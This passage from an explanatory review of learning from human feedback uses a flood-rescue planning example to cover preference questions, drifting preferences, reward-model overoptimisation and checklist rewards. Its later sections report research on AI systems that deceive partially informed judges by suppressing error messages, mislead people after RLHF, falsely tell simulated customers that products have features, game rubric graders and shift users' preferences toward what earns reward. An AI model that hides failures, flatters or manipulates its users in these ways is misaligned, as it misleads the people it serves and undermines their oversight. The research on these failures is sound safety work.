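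Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulating preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding. If the flood system took "hospital first" to mean that the hospital should always outrank the farms, it might never ask about the farms again. They also say the method is not meant for safety-critical work, which would rule out using it for the flood.

### Training the questioner

The users' answers can also train the model that asks the questions. Zhou and colleagues rewarded a smaller language model according to how rarely the user answered "don't care":

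reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of answers)

If the user dismissed 5 of 20 questions, the reward would be −0.25. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to ask the kinds of questions users were willing to answer. This reward requires no expert or finished document, so in principle a system could keep learning while people use it. However, the users in the experiment were again simulated.

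A second version added an expert's judgement. It rewarded the model when an answer brought the collected preferences closer to the target document, and for the quality of the final document. Both judgements required access to the target, which would not exist in normal use.

The gains were modest. When GPT-5 updated the tree and wrote the documents, the average alignment score rose from 0.616 to 0.629 with the users' reward alone and to 0.659 with both rewards. The number of questions also fell during training.

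Zhou and colleagues trained the questioner on only two of the five branches and report that, with the combined reward, it also improved on the other three. With the users' reward alone, and the same supporting models as in training, the scores fell on two of those three.

A model can also exploit that reward by avoiding "don't care" answers, asking only questions that everyone finds relevant, such as whether the hospital matters. A better question might seem irrelevant until its answer changes the plan. For example, the coordinator may not care which channel the boats use until the program reports that one channel passes under a low bridge.

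### Combining words with scores and corrections

A coordinator would probably want to type a rule, drag a boat across the map and choose between two plans, all within a few minutes. Madison and colleagues list combining different kinds of guidance in one learning system as an open research problem. They want staff to be able to correct a plan, stop risky behaviour, announce a change of objective and rule out certain actions, using whichever method fits the moment.

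One solution is to translate everything into statements about reward. In their study of six kinds of simulated feedback, Metz and colleagues show how. A score gives a target for the total predicted reward of a stretch of behaviour, and the error is

(score − sum of predicted rewards)²

If the coordinator gives a plan 4 out of 10 and the predicted rewards add up to 7, the squared error is 9. For a comparison, the error comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A correction becomes a comparison in which the corrected behaviour beats the original, and a demonstration becomes one in which the expert's behaviour beats random behaviour. Once the scales match, a single reward model could learn from ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations by minimising the sum of their errors.

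Metz and colleagues used a simpler method, training a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averaging the predictions. Because the models' outputs were on different scales, an early version first converted each prediction to the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average. For example, if the model trained on scores gives a plan 8, and its average is 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the plan is one standard deviation above average. If the model trained on comparisons rates the same plan two standard deviations above average, the combined value is 1.5.

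Combining feedback types helped when each type was good on its own. In early tests on a simulated running body, every pair that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that test, and including them made larger combinations do worse. These results show that one bad source can make an average worse, but they are weak evidence about how useful corrections from people would be.

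In the main experiments, averaging all six types did as well as the best single type for the running body. For a walking body, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse. Metz and colleagues tried giving more weight to the models that were more certain, but they suspect the certainty estimates were unreliable.

Some guidance should not go into an average. Suppose the coordinator forbids trips upstream after dark. If five reward models each give such a trip +1 and a sixth, which learned the rule, gives it −3, the average is still positive, so the system still sends the boat. It would be safer to keep the rule separate and discard any plan that breaks it.

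A language model can combine guidance more loosely, because one prompt can hold a score, a correction and a rule. But the prompt doesn't fix how much each one counts. Even if the coordinator writes that the rule about darkness has no exceptions, they would still need other software to check that the plan obeys it.

### How long a comment lasts

A comment in a prompt affects the model only while it remains there. GPT-3.5, the model used in the DisasterResponseGPT conversation, could handle 4,096 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The instructions and scenario took up 1,237 tokens, and the three draft plans brought the total to 2,724. After one revision and some advice on drawing a sketch, the conversation had reached 3,835 tokens, close to the limit. Current models can handle far longer conversations, but a new conversation still starts without the old comments unless the program supplies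 them.

A program can make a comment last longer by saving it as a note and adding it to later prompts. This leaves the model unchanged, and a person can read, edit or delete the note. The requirements document that Zhou and colleagues' system produces could serve as such a note, since it records a user's answers in a form that another program can use later.

Training changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Zhou and colleagues used training to change how their model asks questions in general, and kept each user's preferences in the prompt. This division seems sensible because a mistaken note in the prompt takes seconds to delete, whereas removing the effect of a mistaken comment from the weights may require restoring an earlier version of the model or retraining it.

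The flood coordinator's comments should apply for different lengths of time. "No boats upstream after dark" may hold for years, but "Keep two boats at the hospital" should lapse when the generator is running again. If a note records that order without the reason, two boats could stay there long after the hospital stops needing them. Madison and colleagues want planning systems to draw on annotated maps, recordings of planning sessions and reviews of past operations. They leave open how such a system should adapt as the archive grows and its contributors change their minds.

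## What happens when goals, standards or circumstances change?

An agent that learns from people always works from feedback they gave earlier. In the flood, the coordinator's morning answers may be a poor guide by the afternoon for any of four reasons, and what the program should do with those answers depends on the reason.

### Four ways for feedback to go out of date

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the northern channel at noon. Boats can no longer reach the farms that way, but the coordinator still wants the same things. A reward model that learned to rate assignments will keep giving high ratings to those that use the northern route, because the coordinator used to praise plans that took it. A reward that counted people brought to dry land would still be right, and only the policy would need to change.

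*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes as one of two main obstacles to using these methods with people. The other is that agents get few chances to practise in the real setting. Its examples include phone programs that learn when to send health prompts. Health technology can change within a few years, and sometimes the variables that matter change too. More data won't fix that, so designers have to revise the program between deployments. The agent also can't experiment freely to find out what has changed, because people who get badly timed prompts delete the app. In the flood, if a helicopter arrives, feedback can't teach the system to use it until somebody adds it to the list of possible actions.

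Sometimes the goal changes. At two o'clock, regional headquarters orders the coordinator to evacuate the hospital before anyone else. The best plan from one o'clock is now a poor one, although the water, the boats and the people on roofs haven't moved. A fixed reward model still ranks that plan first and gives no warning.

The distinction between these two cases depends partly on what the agent can observe. If the hospital matters more because its generator has failed, an agent with a reading from the generator can learn a lasting rule that the hospital comes first whenever the power is off. Without that reading, the agent gets praise for an action at one o'clock and blame for it at two, even though its observations are the same.

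A trainer's standard can also drift while the goal stays the same, as Ji and Chen suspected of the GUIDE trainers. By evening, the coordinator may give a 4 to plans that would have earned a 7 in the morning. If the plans have improved during the day, a reward model fitted to all the scores may even learn to score better plans lower. Lambert lists as an open question whether labelling preferences all day changes the labeller's own preferences.

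The system can also change what people want. Suppose its plans always leave the farms until last. After three days the coordinator may no longer notice, and may approve plans they would have rejected on the first day. A reward model fixed on the first day would not reflect this change, even if the coordinator had good reasons for it. A model that kept updating would record the approval as a new preference, even though the system's own plans had produced it.

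*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that methods that train a policy directly on preferences, like those that use reward models, assume that those preferences are stable. The distinction in its title matters in practice because someone who contradicts an earlier answer may have changed their mind or just made a mistake.

### What forgetting costs

The simplest remedy is to discard old feedback. Suppose the coordinator made 200 comparisons before the two o'clock order, and only 20 of them depended on the hospital. Discarding all 200 would force the coordinator to repeat 180 answers that are still valid during an emergency. If the system kept them all, the 20 outdated answers would counteract the new ones, perhaps until the coordinator had given about 20 more.

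A compromise is to let old feedback fade. For example, a program could keep an estimate of how highly the coordinator rates a type of plan, and update it after each score:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × score

After a sudden change, this estimate needs seven scores to cover half the distance to the new value, which takes most of a working day at one score an hour. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, one score would be enough, but one careless score would also move the estimate halfway to the wrong value. Random variation in the scores would also cause about two and a half times as much error in the estimate with these weights.

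*PEARL* (2026) aims to forget selectively, using prediction errors to adapt what it has learned when only some users' preferences have changed. In its main experiments, the preferences of a fraction of users reverse abruptly. In a test of more gradual change, the preferences of 75 percent of users shifted over the first three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, PEARL's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a program that always chose the option that currently looked best. The paper's explanation is that PEARL explored more during the shift and used what it found once preferences had settled. The paper did not test preferences that never settle because it considered them unrealistic. That may be true of shoppers, but the priorities of someone coordinating a flood response can keep changing until the flood is over.

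In another approach, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer the reward from examples of a person's choices in its prompt instead of storing a fixed reward, so new examples change the reward without retraining. Choices alone did not determine the reward, so the method also uses how long each choice took. A quick choice usually means a clear preference, but a slow one may mean that two plans are close or that a radio call interrupted the coordinator. Somebody still has to decide which examples are recent enough to include.

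### One mistake or 250

An agent can adapt only if it gets some sign that preferences have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) models a user who gives an instruction in each of T rounds and whose preferences switch at most K times. The agent errs if its action is not the best one under the user's current preferences. The paper proves that an agent's expected mistakes grow in proportion to T if it sees no reason to ask questions and never uses feedback after acting, whereas an agent that corrects itself after the first error following each switch makes at most K mistakes.

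Suppose the flood program chooses between two options, hospital first and farms first, in each of 1,000 rounds. Hospital first is right until some round, and farms first is right from then on. The switch is equally likely to come at any round. Nothing the program observes reveals the switch, so without feedback it can only follow a schedule fixed in advance.

By round t, the chance that the switch has happened is t/1,000. That is the risk of choosing hospital first. The risk of choosing farms first is 1 − t/1,000. The best schedule takes the smaller risk in every round, which means hospital first for the first half and farms first for the second. Its expected number of mistakes is

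[min(1, 999) + min(2, 998) + … + min(1,000, 0)] / 1,000 = 250,000 / 1,000 = 250

An agent that changes course halfway through a 1,000-round run makes 250 errors on average, because it is wrong in every round between its own switch and the real one. An agent that never changed course would make about 500. With 2,000 rounds, even the best schedule would lead to 500 errors on average. An agent that gets feedback on its errors makes only one, when the real switch comes, however long the run.

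### What the proof assumes

The feedback works this well only if the user objects to every wrong action immediately and truthfully, and each objection identifies the right action. The proof also assumes that the agent without feedback observes nothing related to the switch, which makes its task unusually hard. A sensor on the hospital's generator might reveal the change without any complaint from the coordinator.

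An agent could also ask its user whether the hospital still came first. If it asked every 50 rounds, it would make about 25 mistakes on average and ask at most 20 questions. Liang and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the agent finds no round ambiguous. But in their own example, an agent that knew the odds would have a 30 percent chance of being wrong by round 300 if it still put the hospital first, which seems to meet their definition of an ambiguous round. So the result is best read as a warning about agents that do not expect their users to change.

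Liang and colleagues treat questions as the remedy for a different problem, preferences that the agent has not yet learned. If 200 of the 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, and the agent asks two questions with four possible answers each time, the chance of error in those rounds falls to at most 1 in 16. That leaves about 12 mistakes, at a cost of 400 questions. Their combined bound grows with

K + γT / mᵏ

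where γ is the share of ambiguous rounds, and k is the number of questions per ambiguous round, each with m possible answers.

Late feedback weakens the result. If an objection arrives d rounds after the mistake, the agent repeats the mistake in the meantime and errs d + 1 times per switch. With hourly assignments and a four-hour delay, that makes five mistakes instead of one. This is tolerable if priorities change once a day, but if they change every three hours, each objection concerns a priority that has already been replaced, and mistakes again grow with the number of rounds. Prompt feedback, however, can mislead when a decision's consequences come later, a problem that *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises.

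Vague feedback is also a problem when there are many options. "Wrong" is enough to identify the right choice when there are only two, but it rules out just one of the 1,820 ways to divide the boats. An agent that learned only by elimination could need 1,819 mistakes to find the best division. More specific feedback, such as "Send two more boats to the farms", would prevent most of those mistakes.

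Finally, suppose the coordinator objects to every wrong plan but also, by mistake, to 5 percent of the right ones. In the two-option case, an agent that obeyed every objection would make nearly 50 mistakes in 1,000 rounds instead of one. If it waited for two objections in a row, it would make about seven, but it would take longer to respond to every real change. That is a bad trade if the first wrong plan kills people.

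### Rewriting the agent's notes

Liang and colleagues built a program on these ideas. It keeps a set of short written notes about each user and works as follows:

1. It retrieves the notes most similar to the current instruction and scene, and a language model picks out what is relevant.
2. If the notes don't settle the matter, it asks the user and saves the answer.
3. It acts.
4. If the user objects, a language model judges whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping, and condenses it into a note.
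5. It looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, it rewrites the old note, and otherwise it adds a new one.

When the coordinator says "farms first from now on", the program should overwrite the note "hospital first". If it does not rate the two sentences as similar enough, it keeps both notes, which contradict each other. But overwriting deletes the old priority, which may be right again tomorrow. A note that includes the condition, such as "hospital first while the generator is down", avoids both problems. The program can store notes like this, and many of the simulated users in the experiments had conditional preferences, such as coffee normally but herbal tea when drowsy.

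The experiments covered 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated shoppers. A language model played the robot's users. For the shoppers, it answered questions before each purchase, and a set of rules judged the purchase afterwards. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. Liang and colleagues then changed the preferences, reversing the robot users' beliefs and reshuffling the shoppers' tastes, and the agents learned and took a test again. These are the percentages of test tasks they got right:

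| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than a robot with no memory. Once it was confident in its notes, it rarely asked anything, even though the notes were now wrong. The theorem describes this kind of agent. Corrections solved the problem, and adding questions to them made almost no difference to the robot's score after the change.

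The shopping results fit the theorem less well. The agent that only asked questions improved from 34.4 to 56.0 percent after the change, even though its old notes should have misled it. All the agents with memory improved and the one without did not, so the new preferences may have been easier to learn.

In both settings, the simulated users changed all at once and gave prompt corrections, so the experiments test the program under conditions close to those assumed in the proof. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond some basic filtering, the program cannot handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

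### Following a gradual change

When preferences shift little by little, no single mistake marks the change. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, studied this with a program that chooses which sentences from a product's reviews to show a shopper. It gives each of ten themes a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each summary, the shopper gives a rating, and the program multiplies each theme's weight by

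exp(η · (f − b) · z)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Here f is the rating, b is an average of earlier ratings, z is the share of the summary that dealt with the theme, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose there are only two themes, each with a weight of 0.5, and 80 percent of a summary is about packaging. If the rating is 0.3 above average and η is 1, the weight for packaging rises to about 0.55.

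Subtracting b also partly corrects for drifting standards. If the flood coordinator became stricter about everything, the average would fall too, and a 5 that used to count as poor would start to count as good. But the average would also fall if the program's plans became worse. Mediocre plans would then earn credit, because the program cannot distinguish the two cases using ratings alone.

To test how well the program followed a change, Roy and colleagues simulated a shopper whose interest moved steadily from one theme to another. The program's estimate of that interest lagged because each rating arrived only after a summary. A version that always chose the sentences that scored highest under its current estimate recovered poorly, while one that chose partly at random moved to the new theme. Similarly, a flood program that proposes only hospital-first plans may never get feedback showing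 that the coordinator would now prefer a farms-first plan. Proposing one occasionally would reveal this but would take some of the coordinator's attention.

Roy and colleagues prove an upper limit on the program's losses that grows with the total change in preferences. A complete move from one theme to another counts as 2, whether it happens at once or in ten small steps, so the limit depends more on how much preferences change than on how suddenly. They say the limit does not guarantee that the program recovers the shopper's true preferences, and the losses they observed were far below it. The evidence about how well the program tracks changing preferences comes from simulations, because the 61 people they recruited judged only the themes and the finished summaries.

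In a separate comparison, adding a language model's recent choices and their numerical ratings to its prompt seems to have helped it very little. The model earned an average rating of 0.474 with this feedback and 0.468 without it, while PREFER earned 0.701. However, the model was small, and the simulated ratings used PREFER's own themes, which gave PREFER an advantage.

### When the system changes what people want

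So far, preferences have changed for reasons outside the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a system whose actions can change them. They add a variable θ to the usual mathematics, which stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgement. The reward for an action becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, so two versions of the same person can rate the same event differently. The chance of moving to a new situation and a new state of mind is

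T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and since this depends on the action a, the system can influence θ.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Its total is positive from the third step onwards, so it turns Bob into a believer and keeps him that way. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because the original would want the system never to show him the theories and the believer would want it always to.

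Two more of their examples matter here. Derek longs to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A third person clicks on sensational headlines, enjoys them briefly and then trusts the recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what the system should aim for and found a fault in every one:

| Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
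| The person at each moment (real-time reward) | Rewards the system for making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end (final reward) | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in a single step |
| The person at the start (initial reward) | Holds people to wishes they may outgrow, and can still make Derek a miserable poet |
| The person as they would have developed without the system (natural shifts reward) | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone, and can still push Derek into poetry |
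| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of their wishes unchanged (constrained real-time reward) | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead (myopic reward) | Makes the system less capable, and still favours sensational headlines |
| One version of the person that somebody has declared correct (privileged reward) | Somebody has to justify the choice, and pursuing it can still turn the person into someone else |
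| Every version of the person, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing (ParetoUD) | Permits only doing nothing when the versions disagree sharply, as in Bob's case |

Several methods covered earlier resemble entries in this table. Carroll and colleagues place TAMER close to real-time reward because it learns from scores people give while watching it act. They place reinforcement learning from human feedback close to final reward because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn more reward by flattering the reader or hiding information.

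Liang and colleagues' count of mistakes also belongs in the first row, since it judges each action by what the user wants at that moment. Their theorem takes the number of switches, K, as given, but an agent that could influence its user might make fewer mistakes by discouraging the user from changing their mind. Their program isn't trained in a way that would encourage this, but training a successor to minimise the same count over many rounds would create the incentive.

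An obvious way to limit this influence is to have the system plan fewer steps ahead. This rules out any influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive to change someone's mind slowly. Bob is safe from a real-time system that plans only one step ahead. But the person who clicks on headlines is worse off, because the loss of trust comes later and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for it. Designers therefore need to know which kind of influence they face before choosing how far ahead the system should plan.

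All this rests on toy examples, which show that each definition can fail, but not that it would fail in a particular control room. The flood coordinator's views might differ only slightly before and after using the system, and the last definition in the table would then still let the program do plenty of useful things. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are simple, but reply that they gave the system full knowledge of how people's preferences work, which no real system has, and still found that every definition either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious.

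A harder problem is that the more cautious definitions compare the system with doing nothing, and after a month of planning with the program, nobody can say exactly what the coordinator would have wanted without it. Nor can we judge whether an influence is acceptable from the mathematics alone. If the program shows the coordinator a map of isolated farms and the coordinator then gives them priority, the change may have the same formal structure as Bob's conversion, yet most people would call it the result of good advice.

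Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. They suggest aiming for acceptable behaviour rather than an ideal. They also note that their model has no direct way to represent a person's views on being influenced. A coordinator could state those views before the flood season, for instance by asking the program to point out any district the coordinator keeps overlooking, but never to leave out a plan because the coordinator usually rejects it.

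## What if people cannot state or see what a good outcome is?

Every method described so far needs somebody who can eventually tell that one result is better than another. In an ill-defined decision this is hard for at least one of three reasons. The goal may be incomplete, as with the dialysis patient and the people on roofs. The list of options may also be incomplete. The program compares ways of sharing out 12 boats, for example, but the best move might be to borrow a generator for the hospital. Finally, it may take a long time to see whether a decision worked, and people may still disagree about it then.

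When people cannot see the outcome, a bad plan can look good to them. Suppose the coordinator follows the flood on a map that shows a district in green if it has no unanswered calls and in red if it does. In one district the phone mast is down, so nobody there can call and the map shows it green all day. Plan A answers every call from the other four districts, which turns the whole map green. Plan B sends half the boats to the district without phone service and rescues more people, but leaves two districts red. The coordinator gives plan A 9 out of 10 and plan B 4. An agent that learns from those scores will learn to turn the map green even when another plan would rescue more people.

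### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from a judge like this. A sequence of events, s, has a true value G(s). The judge sees only an observation, o, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what might have produced it. When comparing two observations, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the average value under that belief because the true value is out of sight. A reward model fitted to the answers in the usual way therefore learns

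G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the judge thinks possible after seeing o. The agent ends up maximising how good its work looks.

Their main example is an agent that installs a driver and then a second program that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point and the program 10, and a failed attempt at the program costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the user dislikes a hidden failure by a further r points. The user reads only the log. If the log confirms the driver and then stops, either the agent stopped too, or it tried the program, failed and hid the error. Call the user's suspicion of a hidden failure p. A log that stops is then worth 1 − p(5 + r) to the user on average, while a log with an open failure is worth −4. Hiding looks better whenever

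p < 5 / (5 + r)

Suppose r is 5, the installation works half the time, and the user's suspicion is 20 percent. Attempting the installation openly is worth 3.5 points on average and appears to be worth the same. Hiding any failure is actually worth 1 point but appears to be worth 5, so training will favour it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The definition covers any policy that gains apparent reward by making the judge overestimate its reward more than the best policy would, whether or not the agent has anything resembling an intention.

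A more suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose the second program installs only one time in five, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. If the user is 80 percent sure that a failure is hidden when the log stops there, they value stopping at −7 and an open attempt at −1. Training then favours the attempt, even though it loses 1 point on average and stopping earns 1. This is overjustification: the agent accepts a worse result to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to discuss what comes next. Rescue crews would do the same if they stopped to photograph every evacuation.

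The paper's central theorem covers cases where events fully determine what the judge sees. A policy that looks best to the judge but is not optimal must show at least one of these two faults when compared with an optimal policy that does not look best. The result assumes that the judge does not know the agent's policy, since a perfect reasoner who knew it could estimate its value correctly without watching anything.

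Something similar happened with real people who had too little time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave participants 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Training on human preferences made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and 18.3 percent on programming problems. Those models are now old, but a coordinator with 20 minutes is in much the same position as the participants.

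One remedy is to build the judge's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The judge was simulated, and the program was given an exact description of the judge's beliefs. Nobody could write such a description for the flood coordinator. Some differences also don't affect the feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the user minds the suppression.

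Showing the judge more seems the better remedy. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many low-effort judgements with a few fully informed ones that take more effort, or letting the judge question the agent, though they test neither. Before scoring the plan, the coordinator could telephone or radio one randomly chosen district each hour. If the choice were not random, an agent could learn to do well only in the districts the coordinator usually checks.

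### Waiting to see how things turn out

Judges also have to guess about the future, and the agent can influence those guesses. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers had to ask it about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, it scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

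When simulated customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, training the chatbot raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one published exchange, the chatbot said that two of the three products had the screen resolution the customer wanted, though none did. The researchers then showed the customers what they would have ended up with before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value both rose, and the chatbot said that no product qualified.

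The AI system's own model of the world can forecast the outcome, as long as it has no access to the conversation. The forecast may be wrong, but the chatbot is not rewarded for making it wrong. Most of the evidence comes from a language model that played both the customer and the judge, although Liang, Hu and colleagues also report gains in value and satisfaction in an online study with people.

In the flood example, a simulator could show the coordinator where all the boats would be at four o'clock before the coordinator scores the noon assignment. This would help when success becomes clear only later, but it would not settle a dispute over what success is, because somebody would still have to judge whether the simulated afternoon went well.

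### Pushing an imperfect reward model too far

Even when the judge sees everything, the agent trains on a reward model learned from a limited number of the judge's answers. The harder the agent searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, the more likely it is to find behaviour for which the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and much smaller "proxy" models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while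 the gold score rose at first and then fell.

In the simpler of their two methods, the program generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The gain in the gold score followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's choices have moved from where they started, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, equivalent to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and fall to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this form using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

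Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus unrelated noise with the same spread, about half of any apparent gain would still be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point didn't help much either. It had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that have no separate reward model.

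More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. By this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 40 percent. A curve in log M without the square root fitted some of the data just as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowness. The group has not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

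The rule can also guide how hard a program should search. With 200 comparisons from the flood coordinator, log M is about 5, so the program could keep the best of a few hundred typical plans. Picking the best of a million would raise the divergence to about 13. The rule is too rough to set a precise limit for a flood, but it is a reason to distrust a plan selected through a very large search based on one morning's feedback.

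### Breaking the judgement into parts

A judge who can't score a whole plan may still be able to check whether it includes enough fuel or leaves a boat near the hospital. Chatbot developers give AI judges checklists of this kind, called rubrics. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well checklist-based rewards hold up on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak or a strong model to mark answers against the checklist during training, and had three stronger models from different companies check the marks. With the weak marker, the reward for medical answers rose sharply during training, but the share of newly credited items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. A typical error was to credit an item that required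 both A and B when the answer contained only A. With the strong marker, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Better marking did not fix the flaws in the checklist. The three checkers compared medical answers from the model before and after training with the strong marker. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9 percent was for errors or things to leave out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong. The checkers were all language models, and each setting had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

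*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted checklist also lets easy items make up for missing a vital one. Suppose a flood checklist gives 1 point for each of ten routine items and 5 points for reaching the isolated farm before dark. A plan that does everything except reach the farm scores 10 out of 15, beating a plan that reaches the farm and satisfies four routine items, which scores 9. Requiring the vital item before counting the rest would be safer.

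Designers can at least check whether a system is exploiting its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which a second, stronger judge grades the same answers every 20 training steps. If one judge is just more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the system is exploiting the training judge. The paper also describes rubric dropout itself, which removes a random part of the checklist at each step so that the system never trains twice on the same target. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before training starts.

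Another approach is to keep retraining the reward model. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reward model when its verdict on a single step agrees with a combination of the final result and its other verdicts. Together with automatic changes to task difficulty, this raised the accuracy of its single-step verdicts in a text-based game from 47 to 56 percent. But the method needs a final result that software can verify, which an ill-defined decision lacks.

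### Can trainers tell whether their guidance helped?

Suppose the coordinator corrects the program all morning and it produces an updated policy at noon. The update might be worse than the old policy, and the coordinator has to decide whether to use it.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people and a simple game. An agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then chose, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that agreed with most of their corrections. One group was only told that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the board they had just corrected, another saw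 a random board, and the last saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

About a third of the updates did not improve the agent's average score across 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, even though they had heard beforehand that updates could do harm. People who saw the board with the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time and finished with better agents than those who saw a random board or no demonstration.

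The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that one board, and participants found it more helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback. A coordinator who replays this morning's flood with the new policy may therefore be wrongly reassured. A different flood, where the old and new policies send the boats to different places, would be more useful.

The researchers could find the best contrast because the game had a known scoring rule. In an ill-defined decision, which has no such rule, a program could instead look for situations where the two policies act most differently. The experiment did not test this approach, which might turn up differences that don't matter. The participants were also not experts, and the program chose among existing policies rather than training new ones.

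### When is a question worth asking?

An agent can also treat the goal itself as uncertain. It keeps several candidate goals, gives each a probability, and asks the coordinator when the answer could change the plan by enough to matter. Suppose the program thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the hospital should come first and a 40 percent chance that the farms should, and values three plans as follows:

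| Plan | If the hospital comes first | If the farms come first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, most boats to the hospital | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B, most boats to the farms | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| C, boats divided between them | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Without asking, the program should choose plan C, worth 7. If it asks, it can choose plan A or plan B depending on the answer, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Asking therefore gains 2.6 points on average, and the program should ask if the interruption does less harm than that. If the same plan were best under both goals, asking would gain nothing, however unsure the program was, so asking whenever the goal is unclear would waste some of the coordinator's attention.

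The calculation is sound only if the right goal is among the candidates. If the real concern is a water treatment plant that none of the candidates includes, the calculation gives the program no reason to ask about it. The program may also be overconfident, like the household robot in experiments by Liang, Kruk and colleagues, which rarely asked anything once its notes seemed complete. Lang and colleagues suggest that agents should act conservatively when several goals fit the feedback equally well, but leave how to do this to future work.

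### Goals that take shape during the work

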